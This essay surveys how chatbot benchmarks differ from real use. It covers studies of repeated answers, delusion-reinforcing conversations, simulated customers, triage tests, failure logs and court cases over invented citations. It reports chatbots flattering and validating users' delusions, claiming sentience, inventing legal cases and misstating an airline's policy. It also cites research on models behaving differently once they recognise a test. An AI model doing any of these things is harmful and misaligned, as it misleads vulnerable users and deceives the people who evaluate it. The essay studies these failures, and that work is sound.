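Suppose a model answers a question correctly on five of six attempts. Its one-try accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six attempts, and five of them leave out the incorrect attempt, so the chance that all four are correct is 5/15, or 33%. The benchmark's strictest score requires four correct attempts on each of the four versions, 16 in all.

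The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one try, but averaged 85.8% on the strictest score. If errors were spread evenly, a model with 97% accuracy on one try would get 16 correct answers in a row only about 61% of the time (0.97^16). Because 85.8% is much higher, the errors must cluster in certain tasks, while the models are dependable on most others. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

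Someone who asks one of these questions once has a 96% to 98% chance of a right answer, as an ordinary test would predict, so inconsistency alone does not create an evaluation gap. Inconsistency matters more to people who judge a chatbot by its past answers. After several correct answers they may stop checking, and a small change in the question can then produce an error on a task that looks too easy to get wrong.

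Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed in earlier trials, so the models are probably more reliable on everyday easy questions than these scores suggest. People also made mistakes. Individual volunteers were right 90.8% of the time on the original version of each task, even after the team had removed tasks that more than one in four volunteers failed. The team did not test whether people were consistent over 16 attempts.

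### Answers in people's own accounts

A real account may contain months of earlier chats, which the product can use when it replies. In *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to log in to their own accounts, paste in 13 prompts and copy back the replies. They also sent the prompts repeatedly to the same models over the API.

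Replies varied much more in users' accounts than through the API. When the prompt asked for company recommendations, 93% of the API's replies included Tesla, compared with 35% of those from users' accounts. On one medical question from MMLU, replies from users' accounts included all four possible answers.

The study does not show how much accuracy falls in real accounts. Nine of the 13 prompts asked for recommendations, which have no right answer, and the researchers chose the four benchmark questions because the models' answers to them already varied over the API. Switching from the API to people's accounts changed both the product and the personal history, so either could have caused the variation.

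A further test isolated the effect of the user's history. The researchers still used the API but placed either excerpts from real chats or an invented user profile before 514 MMLU questions, for ten simulated users. Every Gemini 2.0 Flash score with these additions was lower than any of its scores without them, though only by a few points. For about a quarter of the questions, each model gave answers with chat excerpts that it had not given in ten attempts without them. The user's history affects these replies even though the user has not misjudged anything.

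### Conversations that reinforce delusions

A product has much more room to behave differently from its model in a long emotional conversation than in a multiple-choice question. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to a user who shows signs of delusion or believes in a conspiracy. The team, mostly from Princeton University, used 14 opening messages on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies, mania and home-made scientific theories. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns. The team ran each opening with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, both on the website and over the API, for a total of 56 conversations.

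Research assistants graded the replies for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and for helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help. ChatGPT-4o showed almost twice as much harmful behaviour over the API as on the website, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5 behaved worse on the website, but the difference was smaller.

Testing only through the API would have overestimated the improvement from ChatGPT-4o to ChatGPT-5, because ChatGPT-4o was more harmful through the API than on the website, while ChatGPT-5 was less harmful. Even on the website, ChatGPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as ChatGPT-5.

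The length of the test also mattered. On the website, the two models suggested outside help about equally often overall, but ChatGPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and then less and less, while ChatGPT-5 did so most near the end. A five-turn test would have favoured ChatGPT-4o, although users probably need the suggestion more after their delusion has deepened for an hour.

Kirgis and colleagues then compared their API results from October 2025 with those that an earlier project, Spiral-Bench, published in August for the same openings. Both used the same API name for ChatGPT-5. In August, the model showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour, and in October the ratio was roughly reversed. OpenAI had probably changed the model behind the name. A researcher who compared the August test with people's conversations in October could easily have attributed the difference to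 the people.

The exact ratios are uncertain because there were only 14 conversations per version and the graders agreed only moderately. The team also did not calibrate the simulated user against real conversations, such as the transcripts in press reports about people harmed in this way. In one conversation, the simulated user described riding in an ambulance and arriving at hospital, apparently typing throughout, and ChatGPT-5 did not question it.

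### People in place of simulated customers

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured what happens when people replace simulated users. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer service for an airline and a shop, and a model normally plays the customer. They had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks. These people received the same instructions as 31 simulated customers and dealt with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

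The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with models simulating customers. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people, but lower with four models trained specifically to imitate users. Zhou and colleagues think the rates were lower because those four models had trouble following the instructions for the role.

A simulated customer tends to give a full name, email address, order number and date in the first message, while a person might write only that they need help with a return. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's messages, and 49% were polite, compared with 15.3%. Simulated patients in the Oxford trial also did better than real participants. In both cases, the simulations underestimated how hard it is to get the necessary information from people.

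Telling a simulated customer to act more human does not always make it more realistic overall. When the team told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in the study, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Another problem was that the benchmark's automatic score was almost unrelated to whether people judged their task successful. The score compares the company's records after the conversation with the records the task should produce. People judged their task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the score failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it passed.

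This could be a sign of over-trust, since customers cannot see the records and may believe an agent that wrongly tells them a booking has changed. But the automatic score can also mark a valid solution as a failure because the benchmark's designers did not expect it. It can also pass an agent that correctly refuses a forbidden refund, while the customer sees only that no refund came. The study does not show how much of the disagreement each explanation accounts for. Its participants were acting out someone else's problem, so they may have cared less about the result than real customers would.

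### The same advice for different people

Advice that is safe for most people can be dangerous for others. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a chatbot how to get in shape for a big event. A suggestion to eat slightly fewer calories is fine for a healthy 27-year-old runner, but not for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia. The paper uses the term "user welfare safety" for how safe advice is for the particular person who acts on it.

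Researchers asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro common questions about health and money. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability. Another model then rated each reply from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once without a profile and once for each user.

Without a user profile, the replies scored about 5 on average. For highly vulnerable users, the same replies scored about 3, or somewhat unsafe on the scale. For the least vulnerable users, ratings of financial advice rose by more than half a point. Safety tests based on an average user therefore miss a risk that falls mainly on people with serious illness, debt or little support.

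To test whether the chatbot would give better advice if users said more about themselves, the researchers added up to five personal facts to each question. Ratings of the replies for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating without a profile. The facts that professionals considered most important helped about as much as those that users said they would be most likely to mention, because the two lists were nearly the same. However, the omissions in the Oxford trial suggest that people may not type what they say they would disclose.

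The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. Kempermann and colleagues did not check the model's ratings against those of human experts, and a model given a long list of hardships may lower its rating even when the advice is suitable.

### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

Most of these comparisons suggest that tests make chatbots look better than they are in use. A dispute over ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 for medical questions, shows how a test can also make them look worse. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), published in *Nature Medicine* in February, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that the product under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. Digital Health's headline, *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*, left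 out the conditions of the test.

The 51.6% is 33 of 64 replies, all about two illnesses. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 28 of 32 replies about an asthma attack and 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. It recommended emergency care in all 128 replies about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. Across all six illnesses, the under-triage rate is 17%. Ramaswamy told Digital Health that the product did well in textbook emergencies but struggled in more nuanced ones.

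The researchers tested the real product, ChatGPT Health, but with unusual messages. They told it to use only the information provided and to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), even if it would normally ask a question first.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, a reply by David Fraile Navarro and colleagues, tested the effect of making models answer by choosing a letter. In a newly written asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose the letter for emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When they could answer the same case in their own words, all three recommended emergency care in all 25 attempts. Two Claude models did so in both formats. The forced choice therefore understated how reliably three of the five models could recognise the emergency.

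Requiring models to answer with a letter did not lower scores overall when Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the original 60 cases to six models over the API. They have since withdrawn their earlier claim that natural conversation restores performance.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 cases | Under-triaged, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
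| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The 50% in the third row depends on how the graders scored the replies, so it does not clearly confirm the original finding. The graders had to reduce each reply to one letter, and every reply they counted as under-triage got the letter for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The typical reply to the diabetic patient without test results advised checking glucose and ketones at once, seeing a doctor the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them.

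Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free-text replies made the decision to seek more urgent care depend on information not yet in the conversation, and 37% included a question for the patient. The test stopped before the patient could answer. A patient who did the checks and reported back might have received the right advice, so the score may be too low. But the Oxford participants often failed to use good advice, and a patient who remembers only "see a doctor today" may be worse off than one who was told plainly to go to hospital.

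The format does not explain all of ChatGPT Health's errors. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 13 of 16 versions of an asthma case that included measurements such as low oxygen and a weak peak flow (how fast someone can breathe out). The six models in the reply received one of those versions with the same instructions and recommended emergency care in all 12 attempts. The product or its underlying model is a more likely cause, and the original study's log lists that model as a smaller version of GPT-5. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself because OpenAI did not offer it in their region.

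Doctors may also disagree about the right answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite guidelines under which the measurements in the asthma case indicate impending respiratory failure. The doctor who reviewed replies for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not agree that the asthma cases required the emergency department. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 failures, so the headline rate depends heavily on that judgement.

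### Models that recognise a test

A message that demands one of four letters and a confidence percentage looks little like one a patient would write. Fraile Navarro and colleagues note that models can change their behaviour when they recognise an evaluation, citing a 2025 paper by Needham and colleagues, *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated*. If a model is more careful when it recognises a test, it will score higher in the test than it performs in real use, regardless of how users behave.

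Wang and colleagues sent the same benchmark questions to both a website and an API, so a model could have recognised the test in either case. If it did, the 3.4-point difference would leave out any further decline when people ask their own questions.

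## Records of real conversations

Logs of ordinary use largely avoid the problem of models recognising a test, because users are asking for their own reasons. But a log has no answer key or comparison group, and it ends when the user stops typing. Researchers have to judge from the text alone whether the chatbot failed and whether the user noticed. There are usually too many conversations to read, so they leave most of that judgement to another model.

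### Failures that users do not mention

WildChat is a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators gave anonymous users free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish the conversations. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, searched the English-language conversations for "invisible" failures, in which something went wrong but the user gave no sign of it. They left out deliberate attempts to make the chatbot break its rules. The first version of their paper, from March 2026, reported that 18% of conversations contained a failure and that 78% of the failures were invisible.

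Both researchers read 100 conversations to work out what kinds of failure to look for. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then tagged the conversations for signs such as factual errors, false confidence and user frustration, and the researchers identified failures from these tags.

The failure rate depends heavily on the labelling method. For a later version of the paper, Potts and Sudhof labelled 100,000 conversations from the same collection using newer models and a different procedure. The failure rate more than tripled, to 63%, so it is a poor guide to how often ChatGPT failed. The share of failures that were invisible hardly changed, at 79%.

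For 94% of conversations in the later version, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on whether there was a failure and whether it was visible. At this stage, both worked from the same short report of tags instead of reading the conversations, which makes agreement easier. When they worked from the conversations alone, they agreed on 86%. Two models can also make the same mistake, which their agreement would not reveal.

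Much of the overall invisible share reflects how short the conversations were. Nearly two thirds of the 100,000 conversations consist of one user message and one reply, and a user who never writes again cannot show that they noticed an error. Counting only conversations with more than one user message lowers the invisible share from 78% to 54.7% in the first version, and from 79% to 50% in the later one. If every failure in a one-message conversation counts as invisible, the drop in the first version implies that about half of all failures came from such conversations.

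### The confidence trap

Potts and Sudhof sort invisible failures into eight types. The type closest to over-trust is the "confidence trap", in which the chatbot confidently gives a wrong answer and the user accepts it. It was among the most common types in both versions.

The paper prints one conversation with this label in full. A user asked which US city had the most gun murders in 2019, and the chatbot named Baltimore. The user asked for the number, and the chatbot gave 348 homicides. The user then asked how many Chicago had, and the chatbot gave 492. When the user asked which city had the most homicides, the chatbot answered Chicago.

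The chatbot did contradict itself, but the user may not have fallen into a trap. The user asked about Chicago straight after the chatbot answered "Baltimore", possibly to check that answer, and received figures that cast doubt on it. The labelling model also recorded that the chatbot had named Baltimore "with no hedging", although the chatbot warned in the same reply that crime statistics vary by source and method.

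A related tag, passive acceptance, raises the same difficulty. It covers users who respond to a wrong answer by asking a follow-up question or trying to use the answer. A programmer who runs faulty code to test it could get this tag, even though testing the code is what a careful user should do.

The most common type is the "walkaway", in which the user stops writing before the problem is solved. Some of these users may have over-trusted the chatbot and believed a bad answer, and others may have seen that it was bad and tried a search engine, but the log is the same in both cases.

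### Whether better models would fail in the same way

The first version of the paper attributes 91% of failures at least partly to the interaction, for instance because the chatbot guessed what the user wanted instead of asking. It estimates that 94% of those interaction problems would persist with a more capable model, which suggests that about 86% of all failures involve a problem that better models would not remove.

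Both percentages come from a model's labels for conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the 94% is a prediction about models that the labeller had not observed. A problem in the interaction can also persist without causing a failure. For example, a user asked whether a newly hired employee in Stockholm could take parental leave, and the chatbot confidently said yes but did not mention the required minimum period of employment. Potts and Sudhof argue that a model that had learned the rule would probably still answer legal questions too confidently, but it would give this user the right answer.

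The later version replaced the prediction with a direct test. Two OpenAI models (GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4) and two Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) answered the user messages from 2,000 one-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original replies to less than 10% for the newer models, a drop of at least three quarters.

| Tag | Original replies | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
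| Answered without asking for clarification | 39.5% | 21.7% |
| Made an assumption without saying so | 15.8% | 10.0% |
| Drifted off topic | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Gave more than the user asked for | 17.2% | 27.9% |

Chatbots answered without first asking questions less often, but they still sometimes did. In the Oxford trial, many people left necessary facts out of their first messages, so even a chatbot with excellent medical knowledge could cause harm by answering without asking for more information.

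The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Potts and Sudhof argue that their labeller, Opus 4.6, can reliably detect failures in WildChat because it is much more capable than the models that wrote the replies. Opus 4.6 has no such advantage over GPT-5.4 or itself, and may miss errors it would also make. They also report that most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but no user saw the new replies, so nobody could have complained.

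Both researchers work for Bigspin AI, and they recommend that developers use their categories to monitor products. They have published their code and data, so others could relabel the conversations.

### Who pushes back

Some users complain more than others, so the number of complaints depends on who is using the chatbot. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, labelled about 27,000 WildChat conversations, 1,000 from each month between May 2023 and July 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated each user's AI fluency, meaning their skill in using a chatbot, from minimal to high.

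The most skilled users had at least one failure in 64% of their conversations, compared with 24% for the least skilled. But only 22.1% of the most skilled users' failures were invisible, compared with 85.6% for the least skilled. That is about 14 invisible failures per 100 conversations for the most skilled users and 21 for the least skilled. The most skilled users also set harder tasks, with an average complexity of 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.5 for the least skilled.

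This pattern comes partly from the definitions. The labeller rated skill from the conversation itself and gave users credit for questioning and refining the replies, but questioning a reply also makes a failure visible. A user's skill still predicted success after Potts and Sudhof adjusted for conversation length and task difficulty, but this adjustment does not make the two labels independent.

Passive acceptance was the strongest single sign of low skill. That fits the idea that inexperienced users trust too much, but most of the answers they accepted seem to have been good enough. The labellers found no failure in 76% of the least skilled users' conversations, and users have little reason to challenge an adequate answer to a simple question.

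The same study shows that logged conversations do not always come from ordinary users. Over a fifth of the sample came from two sources: a prompt for the image generator Midjourney that had spread online, and a stream of messages from a group chat about the game Blockman Go. Potts and Sudhof suspect that the stream came from someone running an automated agent. They excluded both sources from their main results.

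Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) also used WildChat in *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, but looked only at users who wrote again after the first reply. They treated follow-up messages as evidence of what that reply had lacked, and collected 34,876 expectations from 12,000 conversations. GPT-4o's replies to the original questions scored an average of 2.72 out of 5 for meeting these expectations. This method relies less on guessing what silent users thought, but it leaves out those who stopped writing because they were satisfied, gave up or believed a wrong answer. Some follow-ups may also express a new wish that nobody could have predicted from the first message.

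### Nineteen people who reported harm

Most conversations in WildChat are short. To study long ones, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many came through a support group, and journalists referred others. One of the 19 died by suicide. Some similar cases have led to lawsuits.

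The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of more than 20,000 messages per person. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. These logs record what real people wrote as their beliefs developed, whereas the Princeton audit of delusional conversations used a simulated user.

Gemini 3 Flash labelled the messages for 28 features. It marked 15.5% of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking and 21.2% of the chatbots' messages as presenting the chatbot as sentient. All 19 users wrote as if the chatbot were sentient at some point. In 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed to have emotions or otherwise presented itself as sentient.

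These percentages are approximate, because the labels matched the majority view of three human readers on 77.9% of a sample of 560 messages. Errors matter most for rare labels. Researchers read all 133 messages that Gemini had labelled as expressing violent thoughts towards others and confirmed only 82.

After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Claims of sentience by the chatbot also predicted longer conversations. Moore and colleagues suggest that such messages may keep people talking, or may result from people talking too much. A third possibility is that lonely people both talk for longer and become more affectionate.

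After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Users therefore often expressed interest first, and the chatbot's reply gave them a reason to continue, so they were not simply deceived by a chatbot that claimed to be sentient.

None of this shows how often chatbots cause delusions. Moore and colleagues sought people who had been harmed and excluded logs without signs of delusion, so every log in the sample had such signs. Selecting logs this way could produce the same 19 logs whether chatbots harm one user in a thousand or one in a million.

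The sample also cannot show which messages are dangerous. Chatbots may claim sentience just as often to heavy users who come to no harm. Testing this would require logs from people who used chatbots as much as these 19 but reported no harm.

### The developers' own figures

OpenAI and Anthropic can look for warning signs across all their users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what share of weekly users and of messages show each of three kinds of sign. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study led by Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025.

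| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania (OpenAI) | 0.07% | 0.01% | – |
| Suicidal planning or intent (OpenAI) | 0.15% | 0.05% | – |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 0.15% | 0.03% | – |
| Severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality (Anthropic) | – | – | 0.076% |
| User appears to have adopted a distorted belief (Anthropic) | – | – | 0.048% |
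| Severe vulnerability of the user (Anthropic) | – | – | about 0.3% |

OpenAI's figure for suicidal messages includes implicit signs, but its figure for users includes only explicit signs. The three groups of users also overlap, so adding the percentages would count some people more than once.

The 0.07% and 0.076% figures can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of weekly users and the second is a share of conversations. If every conversation carried an independent 0.076% risk, someone who had 20 conversations in a week would have a 1.5% chance of at least one risky conversation. In reality, the same people probably have many of the risky conversations, so the true weekly share of users would be lower. Readers can't calculate that share from the published figures, so they can't tell whether Claude or ChatGPT has the larger problem.

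A small percentage of a large user base can be many people. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people, the figure in City AM's *ChatGPT*. The number over a year could be much larger. If the same people showed signs every week, the yearly share would also be about 0.07%, but if they were different people each week, it would be about 3.6%.

OpenAI's system flagged messages from these 560,000 people, and some of the flags will be wrong. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. In a hypothetical example, 400,000 of the 800 million users show signs, and the system catches 80% of them (320,000). If it also wrongly flags three in every 10,000 of the other users, that adds about 240,000 people. The total is again about 560,000, but more than four in ten of the flags are false.

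The system can also miss people. In a separate announcement, OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be subtle, spread across messages or buried in ordinary conversation. Even a perfect count would not show how many people ChatGPT had made ill, because many of these users would have had symptoms without it.

### Conversations that weaken users' judgement

Anthropic's study comes closer to measuring over-trust. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could lead people to believe something false, let the chatbot make their moral judgements, or act against their own values. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out conversations where this was unlikely, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the risk in the rest from none to severe.

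In a check, over 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's rating. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because two raters picking levels at random would meet it about 62% of the time.

The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three kinds, compared with less than 1% of those about software, the most common subject. The average across all conversations is low partly because so many people use Claude for programming.

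The chatbots most often distorted users' beliefs by validating what the user already believed, for example that family members were conspiring against them, and rarely by inventing facts. Users often asked for this validation and built on it, and rarely questioned it. This is closer to the problem Batista and Griffiths studied, in which a chatbot makes people surer of their own guesses, than to the over-trust in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, where people adopted an answer that the chatbot supplied.

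Users' ratings would not have revealed the problem. The team analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with at least a moderate risk received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. Ratings were lower than average where users had acted on the chatbot's advice in a way that conflicted with their values, probably because many of them had come back to say they regretted it.

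This gives some support to Potts and Sudhof's concern about invisible failures, because some users are pleased with conversations that misled them. But only some users leave ratings, and each rating covers a whole conversation. The data also cannot show whether these users would have preferred a more honest reply.

### Reading trust and belief from a log

A log rarely contains enough evidence to establish over-trust. A capable grader can often identify a wrong answer, but can tell that the user relied on it only if the user says so. In the Claude logs, some people said they regretted sending a message the chatbot had written for them. One wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition."

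Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations. They treat their counts of such cases as a probable lower limit, because someone who takes bad advice may never return to report the result. The real figure could be much higher, although errors by the labelling model could also have inflated the count.

Anthropomorphism is easier to find in a log than over-trust, because people express it in words. Some Claude users gave the chatbot a name, celebrated anniversaries with it and told it they loved it. In one large group of these conversations, more than half of the users described the relationship as real rather than role-play. But wording can mislead, and the labeller also picked up phrases such as "Problem solved, my master" in computer code, and cases where users had ordered the chatbot to call them master.

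What people mean by their messages may also change over time. One of the 19 people in the study by Moore and colleagues began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of a character. The early messages in that log would have looked like harmless play.

The Claude data also link attachment to distorted judgement. When users seemed more attached, their conversations were more likely to carry at least a moderate risk, and that risk was more likely to have led to a false belief or a regretted action. This is some of the largest-scale evidence that people who treat a chatbot as a person are more likely to be misled by it. But the same model rated both attachment and risk from the same text, so an intense conversation could have raised both ratings. Distress could also lead people to become attached to a chatbot and, separately, to misjudge its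 replies.

Under-use is even harder to detect in logs, because a conversation in which someone receives a correct answer and then ignores it looks like a success. In the Oxford trial, more than half of the fall in accuracy at naming conditions came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant one, and a labeller reading only the conversations could not have found that loss. Even perfectly labelled logs would therefore make over-trust look more important, relative to under-use, than it is.

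## Court cases, incidents and developers' accounts of what their tests missed

Court records can reveal more than chat logs because a judge can find out what someone did with a chatbot's answer and make them explain why. A company that investigates its own mistake can add what its testers noticed before release. These accounts can establish that a failure happened, and sometimes how, but not how often it happens, because nobody collects the similar cases in which a user caught the error or no one noticed it.

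### Invented citations in court filings

The first well-known case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Roberto Mata sued the airline after a serving cart hit his knee on a flight, and Avianca replied that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a response, and it supplied court decisions that did not exist. Judge Castel's opinion recounts that Schwartz looked for the full text of one decision, could not find it, and assumed it was unpublished or hard to get. Schwartz testified that he "just never thought it could be made up."

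Schwartz did check, but he explained away the result. His colleague Peter LoDuca, who signed the filing, read it only for style and relied on Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years. When the court demanded copies of the decisions, the lawyers submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had also written. A careful reader would not have believed them. In one, the claimant's name and complaint change partway through, and Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish".

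Schwartz's account may be self-serving, since he gave it while facing punishment, and Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. He fined them and their firm $5,000, partly for standing by the decisions after others had questioned them.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of similar cases called *AI Hallucination Cases*. The database generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, with some exceptions where a party alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it. It leaves out invented citations that no court has addressed.

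According to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), the researcher had collected 2,334 cases by late November 2026. The count fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200.

Some of this decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. In the spring, he described a plateau of 350 to 400 decisions a quarter, but his count for the first quarter has since reached 462. The database grew by 879 cases between 17 May and late November, but the quarterly counts imply only about 700 decisions in that period, so the rest must be older decisions.

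Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, but a Princeton University test gives some reason to doubt this. For *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and looked up the more than 8,000 resulting citations. The early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 did worse again, inventing 6.57% of its citations. OpenAI has released several newer models since then, so Charlotin may still be right about 2026.

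The errors may also be changing form. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a federal appeals court's remark that the errors now often appear as false quotations or misstatements of the law. These are harder to spot than nonexistent cases, so a falling count could partly mean that courts are catching a smaller share of the errors.

If GPT-5.1's errors were independent, a brief with ten citations would have about a 49% chance of containing an invented one. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey finding that most legal professionals now use general-purpose AI tools at work. A few hundred court decisions a quarter is a small number by comparison. Either most lawyers remove the inventions or use more accurate tools, or courts miss many invented citations. Charlotin does not think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

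The Princeton test also shows that this failure is easy to find without users, so invented citations are weak evidence that tests miss failures. They are better evidence about *r*, the share of wrong answers that people catch and correct, which no test of a model alone can measure.

### Who files them

Lawyers are a minority of the people in these cases. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* analysed the US cases in the database up to October 2025 and found 114 involving lawyers or paralegals and 160 involving people who represented themselves. In the UK, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) provisionally attributes 64% of entries to people who represented themselves and 18% to lawyers and their firms. People without legal training may not know how to look up a case, so their failure to check is weaker evidence of over-trust than a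 lawyer's.

About 90% of the law firms in Pfefferkorn's sample had 25 lawyers or fewer, and half had only one. Small firms make up much of the US profession, and large firms have more staff to catch an error before it reaches a judge, so the sample does not prove that lawyers in small firms are more careless. Lee warns that his figures cannot be used to compare error rates between groups, and that including a case in his collection does not prove that anyone used AI.

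Legal cases are probably over-represented among known chatbot failures because filings are public and opposing lawyers have a strong reason to check every citation. Doctors' letters and consultants' reports rarely get such hostile scrutiny. Press coverage is even more selective. A Hawaii lawyer fined $100 over one invented case complained to 404 Media (*18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*, 2025) that this sanction had made the news while other lawyers' sanctions had gone unnoticed.

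### Why warned professionals did not check

In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison expected the publicity around Mata's case to "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. Willison (2025), in a blog post also called *AI Hallucination Cases*, described that expectation as naive. Pfefferkorn found that in many of the cases the lawyer had not understood that AI tools could be wrong. A California lawyer fined $10,000 in September 2025 told the court he had not known that AI often invents sources.

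Some lawyers have continued to misrepresent case law after learning of their errors. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* (2026) describes an Alabama lawyer who learned that he had cited an invented case, promised not to do it again, and then cited more invented cases in the next sentence. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. After learning that quotations in his filing did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

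404 Media collected the explanations lawyers gave courts. Most often they blamed an assistant. A lawyer in Indiana had three days to file, asked a paralegal to write the brief and did not review it carefully. Another in Louisiana had checked the citations, but with a research tool that itself used AI. A lawyer in Washington, DC, who had never had a problem with the AI product from Lexis, a legal research service, admitted ignoring the company's warning about it.

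People who hope to avoid a penalty have reason to choose sympathetic excuses, so their explanations can't establish how common each cause is, only that the same outcome can have different causes. The Washington lawyer trusted the tool because it had worked before. The Indiana lawyer trusted a colleague, was short of time, and may have had no opinion of the tool. None of these explanations requires the lawyer to have seen the chatbot as a person.

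Scientific American reports a Boston University experiment in which researchers warned students about ChatGPT's weaknesses. Students checked its summaries of academic sources more often after a warning about them, but a warning about complex mathematics had no significant effect. Some students said they already trusted ChatGPT with mathematics, and some blamed the time limit.

Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) points out that checking can use up the time the tool saves. It cites research in which service workers skipped checks mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. That explanation fits court filings less well, since the opposing side has every reason to look for errors. Lawyers who skip the check risk a public penalty, which suggests that many of them thought an error very unlikely or did not consider the possibility.

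### A false statement of company policy

A customer has much less reason than a lawyer to check what a chatbot says. On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight. The site's chatbot told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's date. The airline did not allow claims after travel, and a page the chatbot linked to made this clear. Moffatt booked two flights and applied within the 90 days, but did not get the reduced fare.

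In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. Rivers (2024), ruling for a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, called this "a remarkable submission" and read it as in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The company's defence came closer to treating the chatbot as a person than the customer's behaviour did.

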